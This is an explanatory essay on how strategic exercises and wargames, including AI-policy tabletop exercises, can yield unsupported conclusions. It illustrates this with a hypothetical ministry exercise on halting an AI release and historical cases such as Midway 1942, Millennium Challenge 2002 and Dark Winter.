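# When strategic exercises about AI teach the wrong lessons

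## What strategic exercises are and how they produce lessons

A strategic exercise is an organised rehearsal of a possible future, in which participants discuss or make decisions. Armed forces have run them for centuries, and businesses, health agencies and civil ministries have since adopted them. Exercises about advanced AI are more recent. Researchers from Oxford and Cambridge ran an early one in 2017, and governments, research institutes and AI companies now run their own. Exercises appeal to all these fields for much the same reason. A war, pandemic or AI crisis that has not happened has left no record to study, but people can act one out and observe what they do.

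People may draw the wrong lessons from a strategic exercise. The organisers choose the situation, the players and usually the consequences of each decision, so a conclusion can come entirely from those choices rather than from what the players did. Someone who reads the conclusion a month later often cannot tell whether this happened.

### Kinds of exercise

Every exercise starts from a scenario, a description of a situation and its assumptions. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a crisis and say how they would respond, while the organisers introduce new developments called injects, such as a news report or a call from a foreign government. In a wargame, two or more sides oppose each other, and their decisions change what happens next. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) makes this two-way link between decisions and events part of the definition of a wargame. Rubel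 chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, where much of the thinking about failed games began.

Adjudication means deciding what effects the players' actions have. It can rest on rules, dice, a computer model or an umpire's judgement. In small sessions, the facilitator, who runs the event, often adjudicates as well. Military games call the home side Blue and the opposing side Red. A run is one complete playing of the game. After a run, someone writes an after-action report for the sponsor, the body that commissioned or paid for the exercise.

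Practitioners use the names for strategic exercises loosely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) sorts games by size. A decision game takes an hour or two and usually needs no adjudication, a tabletop exercise takes longer, and a full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan. The paper calls its own AI race game a tabletop exercise, although the players' decisions change events.

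The opposite mistake, calling a discussion a wargame, does more harm. Organisations like to do this because the word carries prestige. Insiders call such an event a BOGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) includes an essay by Rubel with a quick test for identifying one, which is to check whether the report describes what happened (plans, decisions and outcomes) or only what people said. A good discussion may be worthwhile, but its report cannot support a claim that "the game demonstrated" anything, because no events took place in it.

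### Teaching, exploring, testing

Suppose a technology ministry wants an exercise about whether to halt the release of an AI model. Before anyone writes a scenario, the ministry has to decide what the exercise is for. *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) distinguishes three uses. A teaching game passes on something the instructor already knows, such as how the ministry's emergency procedure works. An exploratory game helps people find out what matters, such as which facts officials would ask for and which powers they would use first. An analytical game tests a hypothesis, for example that a new emergency power makes a timely halt more likely.

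A test would require the ministry to run the game several times with the power and several times without it, holding everything else constant and assigning players to the two groups at random. Goldblum and Reddie used this method with SIGNAL, a nuclear crisis game in which the researchers control which weapons each player holds. They found some support for the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. They also note that most defence wargames are exploratory but people read them as if they were analytical. A game that is run once has no control case and shows one possible future, with no indication of how likely that future is.

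Other practitioners doubt that experiments can show so much. Weuve and colleagues think it is generally unhelpful to treat games as scientific evidence. They would prefer analysts to work like historians and ask why players made the choices they did. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a trilemma in which analytical usefulness, realism and player engagement conflict. A designer who simplifies a game to get clean measurements may remove details that would have changed how people behaved.

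Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, divides games that inform policy more finely, in a scheme that Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. Designers use a system exploration game to draw out how experts think a problem works, and an alternative conditions game to see what difference a change in circumstances makes. They use an innovation game to find options outside the status quo, and an evaluation game to judge players' actions against a standard. The ministry could reasonably want any of these, but it will not get them all in a single afternoon. Innovation is especially slow. Advocates cite the US Naval War College games between the world wars as proof that gaming produces new ideas, and Bartels attributes those games' influence to years of repeated play with changes to the set-up, roles and rules.

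Exercises used for teaching may also mislead, even though no one will base a law on them. Bartels warns that students in open role-playing games may learn incorrect things that play strongly reinforces, because the instructor cannot check everything the players tell each other.

### From the sponsor's question to the reader

Suppose a ministry has already drafted a bill that would let it halt the release of an AI model for thirty days, and it pays a consultancy to run a half-day exercise. In the scenario, government testers report on Monday that a model due out on Friday can break into banking systems. Eight officials play the ministry and two play the company. On the scenario's Wednesday, the officials order a halt, and the facilitator rules that the company obeys. The consultancy concludes in its report that the power works quickly enough to stop a release, and the minister reads a one-page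 summary.

Problems can start with the question an exercise is meant to answer, as when a ministry wants to hear that its bill works. *Your boss, players and sponsor* (Downes-Martin, 2012) lists three groups that can spoil a game: the director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. Superiors second-guess the design, sometimes during play. Senior players try to redesign the game from the moment they arrive. Downes-Martin watched a retired three-star officer do this and seriously damage the results for the four-star officer who had sponsored the game. Sponsors too often bring an answer they want to promote.

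Downes-Martin takes from the physicist David Goodstein three conditions present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The people involved thought they knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects experiments to repeat exactly. All three fit the ministry's exercise, even if everyone in it is honest. His remedy is to interview the sponsor in person for an hour, asking what the sponsor wants, why, what has prevented it so far, and how soon the sponsor will move to another post. The question about obstacles would have been useful here. If the bill has stalled because legislators doubt that companies would obey it, the exercise should examine whether they would. His evidence is professional experience and a couple of anecdotes, which show how pressure works but not how often it ruins a game.

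The consultancy then writes the scenario, which contains its assumptions. An assumption is something the designers put into an exercise, while a finding comes out of play and could have been different. Here the designers assume that the testers are right and that the only copy of the model sits on the company's own servers. If the officials then spend a day and a half arguing over who may sign the order, that is a finding. Designers can blur this distinction without noticing. For example, if a briefing pack has four pages on the halt power and one line on negotiation, players will use the halt power.

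Well-written scenarios can create a second problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe scenario planning as preparation for futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely. After spending a morning on one such future, with named banks and an angry chief executive, people may think it more likely than they did before. This is vivid-scenario bias, the tendency to judge an event more likely because one has imagined it or heard it described in detail. Psychologists have tested the effect in experiments.

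The players then make their decisions. Rubel points out that every game rests on a tacit assumption that they will make the best decisions they can, and that several things undermine it. Players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in life, partly because no lives are at stake and partly because nothing happens after the last move, so the officials who order the halt on Wednesday will not have to meet the company's lawyers the following week. Weuve and colleagues also observe that people playing roles above their experience drift back to the level they know, so a junior official playing the minister may spend the session on the wording of the press notice.

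Organisers can fix an outcome most easily through adjudication. Rubel distinguishes rigidly assessed games, in which the rules determine what happens, from freely assessed ones, in which umpires decide. Those umpires may know what situation the next phase requires and work backwards to events that would plausibly lead to it. The consultancy's facilitator, for example, has the company obey because a press conference must be staged at three o'clock. Organisers are railroading when they steer play to the same outcome whatever the players choose. Rubel does not think that working backwards makes a game worthless, since a class may need to reach a certain point to practise what comes after it. But nobody can use such a game to see who would win. The most famous dispute over umpires' interventions concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise.

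Rubel observed a subtler case in the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000. The players commanded forces in a crisis that called for very fast decisions. A small cell of experts played the national leadership above them and, under pressure from the game's directors, approved actions quickly and aggressively. Blue struck first and won a crushing victory. The official report praised the speed that networked command made possible. Rubel judged the leadership play so unrealistic that the game could not support this conclusion, because the organisers had created part of the speed themselves by pressing for quick approvals.

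Computer models can contain assumptions that even the people running the game don't know about. Rubel recalls air commanders who kept complaining about their results in a game for war college students. Staff eventually found that the software gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night, a figure that dated from before night-vision equipment.

The debrief, which military gamers call a hot wash, follows play. Downes-Martin estimates that 90 per cent of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless someone records it immediately. In the ministry's debrief, the facilitator asks whether the power was helpful and everyone agrees that it was, but nobody asks the two people who played the company whether they would have obeyed.

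So the minister receives a report whose main claim rests on a ruling it does not mention. Weuve and colleagues call this kind of reporting "declaring victory" and hold that analysis should deliver issues raised, not lessons learned. A fair report on the ministry's afternoon exercise would state that officials took a day and a half to agree who could sign, and that the facilitator assumed the company would comply. Bartels's *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016) explains that the first readers know how the game worked but later ones do not, and cannot judge whether the findings are credible if the report leaves out the design. Many designers are also contractors who hope for the next commission. The minister comes away more confident in the plan than the exercise justifies.

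### A classification of failures

*Wargame Pathologies* came from an attempt by staff of the Naval War College and CNA, a US research organisation, to list the ways military games go wrong. Rubel proposed five broad types. Downes-Martin and others expanded the list to 21, but the group worried that it was only remembering bad games, so it started again from the parts of any game and asked how each could fail. For each part, the table gives one failure and a version of it from the ministry's exercise.

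| Element | A failure that Weuve and colleagues describe | In the ministry's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The sponsor wants something no game can deliver | The ministry asks for the probability that a company would obey |
| Scenario | It stops too early to show the results of players' actions | Play ends on Friday, before the company goes to court |
| Database (the facts and figures in play) | The information is wrong or incomplete | The test scores come from an older model |
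| Models (tables or formulas that turn actions into results) | Designers use a model outside the conditions it was built for | A formula for product recalls sets the speed of withdrawal |
| Rules and procedures | Situations arise that no rule covers | The company releases the model abroad |
| Infrastructure | Stand-in equipment does not match the real thing | Officials share one room; in a crisis they would be in four buildings |
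| Participants | A critical role is missing | Nobody plays the banks |
| Analysis | The "quick look" becomes the only look | The one-page summary replaces the full report |
| Culture and environment | Players will not go against their institution's norms | No one overrules the ministry's lawyers |
| Audience | Players hold back because of who will read the report | Officials keep quiet about gaps in the bill |

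The list is a checklist for designers. Weuve and colleagues do not call their approach scientific, and they give no figures for how common each failure is. Under their definition of a pathology, a healthy game is one that meets its objectives, so an exercise meant to win votes for the bill would count as healthy if it won them. They see part of this problem. They count a pre-ordained outcome as a failure, and concede that a healthy game can still have "noxious side effects".

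Thirteen years later, a working group of 17 wargamers took up the point. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes the opposite of a valid and useful wargame as one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". A visibly bad game does little damage, because no one believes it. The group found that deception can occur in every phase of a wargame, and that the most innocent kind comes from people who are sure they are right and want to keep contrary evidence out.

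### What an exercise can justify

Rubel argues that games yield "indicative" knowledge. They can point to possibilities and likely causal links, provided that what the game leaves out does not matter too much. The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, similarly holds that games can help explain how and why an outcome came about, but do not predict what will happen.

Some lessons are more reliable than that. Rubel describes a state emergency agency that learned, during a homeland security game, that it had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive automatically. That rule applies in real disasters too. He makes the same point about games in which staffs actually command and communicate with one another, since that part of the game isn't simulated. In the ministry's exercise, the confusion over signatures involved real officials and their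 real procedures, so the ministry can act on it immediately, but the company's obedience was entirely simulated.

Running more games improves the lessons less than one would expect. Rubel describes a large military organisation that pooled results from many games and gave more weight to whatever came up most often. These results were mainly comments from senior experts, and organisers kept inviting the same people, so one person's favourite opinion could appear as a recurring finding. Results from games with different aims also cannot simply be combined, because ships may sink in one game because the defences failed and in another because the umpires needed something for the staff to report. The Hoover Institution nevertheless wants more analysis of patterns across games. Rubel allows that games can be compared if designers plan for it from the start, so the two positions are compatible,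 but few designers do this.

Rubel also warns of the reverse error, ignoring lessons that a game does offer. Naval War College games in the 1920s and 1930s repeatedly indicated that the US fleet would need island bases on its way across the Pacific, but the navy took many years to give up the idea of sailing straight from Pearl Harbor to the Philippines. He calls such unwelcome results "whispers".

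A wrong lesson is a conclusion that the exercise does not support, even if it later proves true. If a real company obeyed a halt order within a day a year later, the consultancy's conclusion would have come true. It would still be a wrong lesson, because the facilitator's timetable would have produced the same conclusion even if real companies sued. Rubel notes that a right decision, one likely to bring the benefits the decision maker had in mind, can fail through bad luck. A well-supported finding can mislead in the same way.

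The minister has to decide before the event, when nobody can see whether the conclusion is true. The minister can check whether it follows from what the players did, and for an event that may never come, there will never be any other check. This check therefore matters even though one might object that only truth matters in the end, and Rubel himself defines valid knowledge by its usefulness in solving problems.

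### Why AI exercises are especially exposed

The closest published parallel is cyber conflict. *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (Kollars and Schechter, Atlantic Council, 2021) applies the classification of Weuve and colleagues to cyber wargames. An umpire in a naval game can look up a missile's range and its chance of a hit. Cyber weapons have no agreed set of figures, because companies, government agencies and hackers each hold part of the data and have reasons not to share it. Designers therefore rely on expert judgement and sometimes invent numbers on the spot. The problem is worse in AI exercises about a race between great powers for transformative systems, or about a model that escapes its developer's control. Umpires then have no earlier case to check their rulings against, and players have little basis for challenging them.

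Few experts could challenge an AI exercise, and many of them know each other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that existing facilitators of their AI game recruited new ones through professional networks, and that players came by word of mouth, largely from circles already interested in AI risk. The same few people may write the scenario, rule on the moves and draft the report. When several AI exercises agree, it may be because the same group of colleagues shaped them, much as in the military system that kept counting the same senior guests.

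The facts behind a scenario can also change. Kollars and Schechter remark that no one begins a Pacific scenario by asking players to assume that the ocean works as it did last time. In a cyber game, someone does have to ask players to make that kind of assumption about the technology. Between two runs of a Naval War College game on critical infrastructure, in 2017 and 2019, the financial sector moved so far into cloud computing that the second game had to represent different infrastructure. With AI, the facts can change that much in a few months. In the ministry's scenario, the dangerous model was on one company's servers, so a halt order to that company could contain it. If a rival publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download that autumn, the order no longer keeps the capability out of circulation, but the minister still has the one-page summary stating that the power to order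 a halt works in time.

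## Midway 1942 and Millennium Challenge 2002: results overruled during play

In the ministry's invented exercise, the facilitator ruled on a question that the players never had a chance to contest. In two well-known military games, the players reached an answer and the people in charge overruled it. The Japanese navy did this in May 1942 while rehearsing its attack on Midway Atoll, and the US military did it in Millennium Challenge 2002. The American exercise partly fits the account that writers on wargaming often give of both games, in which timid or dishonest umpires suppress a true result and the organisation suffers for it. The evidence for that account is thinner for Midway, where overturning one of the results may have been justified.

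### The game aboard the *Yamato*

By the spring of 1942 Japan had won a string of victories in the Pacific, but its attack on Pearl Harbor had missed the US aircraft carriers. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of the Combined Fleet, wanted to draw them into battle by seizing Midway. The army and part of the naval staff opposed him until 18 April, when US bombers from a carrier raided Japan. *Improving Operational Wargaming* (Hanson, 2016), a study written at the US Army's staff college, reconstructs the war game that followed and applies Weuve and colleagues' list of failures to the Japanese preparations.

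Under the plan, Admiral Chuichi Nagumo's carriers would knock out Midway's airfield with one round of air strikes, and troops would land three days later. The planners assumed that the US fleet would be at Pearl Harbor until the attack began and would then need three days to reach Midway. From 1 May, officers played the plan through aboard the battleship *Yamato*. The staffs worked separately and sent each other messages by runner, to imitate the difficulty of command at sea. Yamamoto's own chief of staff, Matome Ugaki, was head umpire. The plan now needed only the emperor's approval, but most of the players had had little time to read it.

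The umpires set aside two results. In one, the Red player brought the US carriers out early and caught Nagumo's ships from the flank, damaging them badly. An umpire declared the move "impossible", put the US carriers back and had the turn replayed, although the Red player pleaded with him in tears. In the other, B-17 bombers attacked from Midway, and the umpire Masatake Okumiya threw dice, arrived at nine hits and ruled that the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga* had sunk. Ugaki cut the hits to three, so that the *Kaga* sank and the *Akagi* survived. When play moved on to New Caledonia and Fiji, a lost carrier was back in the fleet. Hanson calls it the *Akagi* but probably means the *Kaga*, the only one Ugaki had left sunk.

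After that, the invasion succeeded without difficulty, as did simulated conquests as far away as Australia and Hawaii. The emperor approved the plan almost unchanged on 5 May. Hanson concludes that Yamamoto wanted the game to be a formality. He considers the alternative, that nobody changed the plan because it had passed the game, but replies that this only raises the question of how much of a test the game had been.

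Even without a ruling, rank discouraged some objections. Nagumo, who played himself, had always opposed the operation but raised no objection during the game. Yamamoto had criticised him for a lack of aggression after Pearl Harbor, and Nagumo said in private that he would rather die at Midway than be branded a coward.

Yamamoto took the danger more seriously than the popular story implies, and he acted on a version of the Red player's warning. At the end of the session he asked what the carriers would do if the US fleet ambushed them while their aircraft were away bombing the island. Nagumo's air officer answered with a motto that means roughly "We'll wipe them out!" Yamamoto was not satisfied and ordered Nagumo to keep half of his level bombers in reserve, armed with torpedoes, in case the US carriers came early. Nagumo's force did not follow the order in the battle, and some historians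 regard this as the largest single cause of the defeat.

### Whether the game foretold the defeat

On 4 June US aircraft fatally damaged all four of the Japanese carriers in the battle. The U.S. Naval Institute (2002) described the game in its magazine as "eerily prescient", because several Japanese carriers were sunk in it, and the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors. Whether that description is fair depends on how good the evidence is and on what a game can predict.

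The account of the bombing ruling comes from a memoir by Okumiya, the umpire whom Ugaki overruled, and Mitsuo Fuchida, a naval aviator. The historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully have since accused Fuchida of deliberately misrepresenting many events. Hanson still uses the memoir, arguing that the disputed passages mostly concern decisions in the battle itself, and adds corroborating sources where he can. The corroboration for the bombing ruling is weak. Parshall and Tully also describe it, but they cite the memoir, and they record the *Akagi* as undamaged where the memoir has it slightly damaged. Okumiya was in the room, which makes his account more credible, but he wrote it after the battle's outcome was known, about a decision that had gone against him. Hanson cites a different Japanese writer for the Red player's tears, Masataka Chihaya, whose essay attacks the navy's overconfidence.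 It is reasonable to believe that senior officers overrode unwelcome results, but the exact numbers and what Ugaki was thinking are much less certain.

Even if the memoir is right in every detail, Okumiya's nine hits came from one throw of the dice, which is not a forecast. A lower throw would have left both carriers afloat under the same plan. Nine hits was also a high figure, because bombers flying level at high altitude seldom hit ships. Hanson allows that Ugaki may have been well justified in correcting the result, though not in dismissing the danger from the air. The two carriers sunk in the cancelled ruling were also lost in the battle, but dive-bombers from the US carriers did the fatal damage, and the B-17s hit nothing.

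The flank attack was closer to what happened in the battle. Hanson writes that the US fleet struck at essentially the same time and place as the Red player had, but the Americans were there because they had decoded Japanese radio messages, which Yamamoto's staff had no reason to suspect. The Red player's move was valuable because it showed that the plan, as it stood on 1 May, made no provision for the US fleet arriving early. The planners had assumed that the fleet could not come so soon, and the umpire relied on the same assumption to throw out the one move that tested it. The ruling would have been just as bad if the Americans had stayed in port.

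The game, which had tested a force of six carriers, was also out of date within days. On 7 and 8 May, in the Battle of the Coral Sea, US aircraft put one of the six, the *Shokaku*, out of action for months and destroyed so much of another's air group that it could not sail either. Three bombs had been enough to cripple the *Shokaku*, which was new evidence of how much damage a carrier could take. The commander from the Coral Sea reported to a second session aboard the *Yamato* on 25 May, but Hanson finds no sign that anyone looked at the plan again, and the force sailed with four carriers.

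Hanson suggests that a wartime Japanese staff may have been culturally incapable of the self-criticism that a good game needs. His own account contains evidence against this, because the same officers could act on a bad result when the decision was still open. In a September 1941 game of the Pearl Harbor attack, a Red commander who had watched US defence exercises there found the attackers with patrols, broke up both waves and sank two carriers. The planners kept that result and changed the route so that the fleet came from the north and made its final run at high speed by night. In February 1942 the navy gamed an attack towards India, which Ugaki himself favoured, and dropped the idea after the game went badly.

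### What Joint Forces Command wanted to show

Congress ordered Millennium Challenge 2002 as an experiment in how US forces would fight after 2010. Joint Forces Command, a headquarters set up to get the military services to work together, spent two years and $250 million on it. About 13,500 service members took part from 24 July to 15 August, at 17 simulation sites and nine live training grounds. In the scenario, set in 2007, a rogue general controls half of a Gulf state and has chemical weapons and ties to several terrorist groups. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which draws on interviews with most of the senior officials, gives the fullest account of the exercise.

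The command was testing a concept called rapid decisive operations, which was meant to settle in weeks a conflict that would otherwise take months. Four ideas supported it:

- *Effects-based operations*: commanders choose each action, military or not, for its predicted effect on the enemy's whole society.
- *Operational net assessment*: a pooled body of intelligence tells them what those effects will be.
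- *The standing joint force headquarters*: a permanent team of 55 specialists joins a commander's staff when a crisis begins.
- *The joint interagency coordination group*: civilian departments have a place in the military planning.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general who distrusted the concept being tested, led the opposing team. He read the planning papers before play and quotes them in his *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The exercise was meant to "demonstrate and assess" the concept, and the analysis plan defined success as its "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision". Rejecting the concept did not count as success. Before the exercise began, General William Kernan, who headed the command, called it "the key to military transformation".

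There had been warnings in a smaller game the year before. The control group told Van Riper that US forces had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the Blue commander had never learned where they were. The designers had assumed that future sensors would find them. Zenko relates that the command then reported to Congress that the game had supported effects-based operations. Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge, in War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, add that independent analysts had recommended scrapping concepts after smaller trials, and that the command replaced the analysts.

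The annual games of the army, navy and air force were under similar pressure. Haffa and Patton (2001), who had played on both sides and served as assessors, described these games a year earlier in *Wargames*. Blue usually won. Haffa and Patton warned that controllers push towards a desired outcome, some unconsciously. In one air force game the computer models fell so far behind that the assessors had to estimate Blue's losses from a missile attack themselves, a method known to insiders as "make stuff up". Haffa and Patton thought the estimate was reasonable and somewhat favourable to Blue. Sponsors can also protect a conclusion after a game that was run fairly. When play suggested that an enemy could keep US aircraft away from nearby bases, few air force players argued for buying more long-range aircraft and fewer short-range fighters. The usual response was that the force would not go without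 access to those bases.

Van Riper complained about the missiles and was promised that the next exercise would be honest and free. Kernan repeated the promise in public on 18 July: "This is free play. The OPFOR [opposing force] has the ability to win here."

### The opening attack

Van Riper had 90 people against a Blue team of 350 under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. He expected Blue to intercept his communications, so he sent sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields signalled to pilots with lights instead of radio. Blue issued an eight-point ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. The US government had recently announced a policy of striking threats before they materialised, and Van Riper decided to strike first. On 26 July he rehearsed over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and noticed no reaction. The next morning he saw more amphibious ships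 enter the Gulf and concluded he had to strike.

Missiles came from shore launchers, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats packed with explosives charged the fleet. Zenko counts 19 US ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier and five amphibious ships. Van Riper said the attack took five minutes, perhaps ten.

Some of this success was due to the software, as Kernan explained at a Pentagon briefing on 17 September (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Real ships were taking part in the landing exercise, and civilian shipping confined them to narrow training lanes near the American coast. The simulation placed the imaginary fleet in matching positions. Ships that would normally have fought from over the horizon were therefore in plain view of the enemy shore, and "that's about the time he attacked". The staff had also disabled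 the fleet's automatic defences, because their software came from a model of war on the open sea and had started firing at airliners and merchant ships in the crowded Gulf.

Van Riper's report deals with a different flaw, which was that the software did not let Blue's missiles shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer with thirty years of experience in surface warfare learned of this after he had judged the damage. He removed every hit of that kind and recounted, which restored only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. The recount answers that objection well, but it does not establish how many ships the same attack would have sunk far out at sea with their defences working. The figure of 19 therefore calls for the same caution as Okumiya's nine hits. Commentators have nevertheless given this game, too, a reputation for predicting later events. The National Security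 Archive (2024), a research group that obtains secret government records, quotes one of its fellows as saying that Van Riper's findings foreshadowed US difficulties in Iraq.

Major General Dean Cash, who ran the experiment, could see both sides' moves and knew the strike was coming. He watched to see whether operational net assessment would warn the Blue staff, and it did not. "Well, obviously, it failed," Cash told reporters. A Blue intelligence summary from mid-July had noted that the enemy seemed to be training to hit a large ship with missiles from the air and the surface at once. This finding does not depend on the missiles, and neither the ships' position nor their disabled guns can explain why the staff did not anticipate the strike.

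### Restarting the exercise

Kernan ordered the control group to refloat the ships. Critics usually start with this decision, but it is the easiest to defend. Paratroopers and marines were waiting at real bases for a landing that Congress had required the command to rehearse with live forces. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours because they were needed for the war in Afghanistan. "I didn't have a lot of choice," Kernan told Zenko. Stopping would have wasted thousands of people's training, and no one would have learned more from the sinking.

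A restart can add to what a game teaches because the players face the same problem twice. Bell said that Van Riper had "sunk my damn navy", and Bell's team used the experience to fend off later attacks. Bell set up at least 20 opposing teams in his later commands. Hanson argues that umpires may change an outcome to serve another legitimate aim, as long as they record the change and the reason.

According to Van Riper, the control group officially recorded four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, instead of recording that the fleet had been sunk and then restored. It had worked backwards to that figure from the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to carry on. He warned that an analyst who used the simulation's losses would reach very different conclusions from one who used the official losses, and that the land and air battles had the same discrepancy for the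 rest of the exercise. Recording the sinking and the restart would have preserved the simulation's result, but the official figure replaced it.

### Limiting the opposing team

After the restart, the control group took away Red's options one after another. Some limits dated from before the attack, and most had a practical reason. The table lists five limits that Van Riper describes, the reason he was given for each, and the claim that each made untestable.

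| Limit on the opposing team | Reason given | What Blue's success could then not show |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on US forces while they sailed to the Gulf before play began | Blue could not revise its orders in that interval | That the force could reach a defended region |
| No shooting down of a chartered airliner carrying troops or supplies | The computer processing the deployment was short of memory because of real operations | That deployment would continue under attack |
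| No nerve gas against an invasion | It did not suit the character written for the Red general | That the concepts work against an enemy who uses such weapons |
| Air defence radars switched on for Blue to destroy, and any survivors switched off | The live landing had to go ahead | That Blue could open a safe route for its aircraft |
| Surrender of the garrisons on two of four islands | Blue could not assemble enough force to attack all four | That Blue could take the islands |

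The defence is stronger in some of these cases than in others. Kernan said that if Van Riper had spread lasting chemicals over a landing zone, real commanders would have waited or gone elsewhere, but the exercise had no spare time and no other landing site. That is a fair reason to forbid the move, but the explanation kept changing. On 29 July the exercise director told Van Riper that using gas was out of character. On 1 August the control group said that Blue's response would involve matters too secret for the exercise. Cash later returned to the argument about character, and Van Riper replied that the profile he had been given clearly included using chemical weapons if Blue invaded. By 3 August the retired general advising Blue controlled where Red's chemical weapons were.

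The timetable for live troops did not justify other orders. The rules for the night hours changed twice in two days, and one version read, "red forces will not initiate combat but blue may". From 29 July the exercise director sent orders to Van Riper's chief of staff instead of to Van Riper, who gave up command that week and stayed on as an adviser. After Blue had failed for days to find the enemy general, the control group began to script his location, and a Blue raid caught him on schedule on 9 August.

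This is full railroading, although each step looked like a small practical fix. Van Riper wrote that most of the encounters after 29 July had been "built backward" from a conclusion that the control group wanted. He is not a neutral witness, since he set out to beat the concepts as well as the Blue team. But he also rated the damage done by each limit and called several minor, including slanted news reports and crude modelling of Blue's infrastructure. The strongest support for his main charge comes from the exercise's sponsor, Joint Forces Command. In a passage of its final report that Zenko quotes, it conceded that it had constrained free play "to the point where the end state was scripted" and that this had ensured a Blue victory.

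Kernan's defence was that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. He said that troops practise known methods in an exercise, while an experiment tests a hypothesis, which gives the organisers more reason to interfere. The distinction is useful, but it is a reason to interfere less in an experiment. Paratroopers who jump from a real aircraft get their practice even if the enemy has orders to lose. An experiment tests a hypothesis only if the result can go against it, and Blue was going to win whether or not the concepts worked. In War on the Rocks, Anderson and Dilegge therefore advise against ever combining a game, an experiment and a live exercise.

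A scripted battle can still teach something about matters outside the script. Kernan said he made Blue carry out one raid because he wanted to see how quickly the staff could plan it, whether or not it succeeded. During the landings, Bell directed more than 400 planners and commanders from a transport aircraft and lost contact for only about 15 minutes. The general and his equipment were real, so this test would have been just as informative if every simulated ship had sunk. But it was easier than it would have been in practice, because the command had supplied everyone with identical hardware and software, which actual headquarters do not have.

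### Reporting the result as validation

Blue finished the exercise with the shipping lanes open and the enemy's air and naval forces destroyed. Van Riper emailed his complaints to colleagues, and someone passed them to the *Army Times*. He told the newspaper, "They had a predetermined end, and they scripted the exercise to that end," as quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). Officials responded to the charge of rigging, and according to Zenko, senior officers insisted at press conferences that the exercise had validated all 11 major concepts. A magazine published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that the exercise had "tested and validated" them.

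The wrong lesson came from the claim of validation, which treated the exercise as evidence that the concepts would work against an enemy who was trying to win. Refloating the fleet misled nobody who knew about it, and a tightly limited enemy is acceptable in a training event. The command could have truthfully announced that its troops had rehearsed a landing against an opponent under orders not to stop them, but no one could have concluded much from that.

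The clearest case is a smaller one, a special forces raid on a terrorist group that Blue planned early in the exercise. At a review on 1 August, Blue's commander cited the plan as a sign that operational net assessment worked. Van Riper reports that the information had come directly from a cell in the control group, and that staff later "reversed-engineered" the operation to connect it to the database that was supposed to have produced it. The organisers had therefore manufactured the evidence for operational net assessment, which had just failed to alert Blue to an attack on its whole fleet.

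Kernan was more careful in September than the officers who had spoken in August. He said that only two of his four main ideas were going forward for approval. Effects-based operations "ain't ready yet", he said, and the tools for net assessment did not exist. He denied having fixed anything in advance. He also said he believed that effects-based operations would become the way the nation fought, so the poor trial had done little to reduce his confidence. Even an unscripted game could not have given him the validation he wanted. Bartels explains in War on the Rocks that validating a model means checking it against the real world, and a game set in the future has no real-world data on weapons or opponents that do not exist yet.

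People who had not been present then had to judge the results from what the command told them. At the commander's request, a panel of outside advisers reviewed the outcome and published its views in the Defense Science Board's *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003). The panel worked from short presentations and did not examine the design or conduct of the exercise. It was impressed by the standing headquarters and the communications tools, whose merits depended little on who won the battles. It was not convinced that the exercise had revealed much about effects-based operations, and it had trouble working out what net assessment was. It complained that the presentations did not separate what had happened from opinions about it. The panel also could not tell how far the exercise had included an enemy's attempts to keep US forces out of the region, although Van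 Riper had opened with such an attempt and sunk the fleet.

The full record came out slowly. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* opens by describing the exercise as the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". The same 752-page document, which the public could not read for years, contains the admission about the scripted ending. Van Riper had given six copies of his own report to the command's leaders in 2002 and heard nothing back. According to the National Security Archive, a researcher requested it in 2013, five agencies reviewed it, and the Pentagon released part of it in 2024. In an interview reprinted in *The Millennium Challenge Of 2002* (2025), Van Riper said he was less angry about the wasted $250 million than about an unvalidated idea being exported to the forces who would have to use it.

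## Pandemic exercises: an assumed infection rate and the wrong disease

An exercise can also mislead when nobody interferes with play. In June 2001 former US officials played through a smallpox attack in an exercise called Dark Winter, and in October 2016 British ministers and officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The organisers of both seem to have acted in good faith, and many of their warnings were sound. But journalists reported Dark Winter's casualty figures as its results, although those figures followed from an infection rate the designers had chosen. And the British government, after years of rehearsing for influenza, had few plans for a coronavirus.

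### A smallpox attack in three meetings

Dark Winter took place at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. Staff of the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense and of ANSER, a research institute, wrote and controlled the exercise. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the President. James Woolsey played the director of central intelligence, a post he had once held, and the governor of Oklahoma played himself. Working journalists questioned the "President" at a press conference. Lakoff, in *Unprepared*, describes the exercise as part of an effort by biodefence advocates to convince officials that an attack with no precedent was a serious threat, which makes it a teaching exercise.

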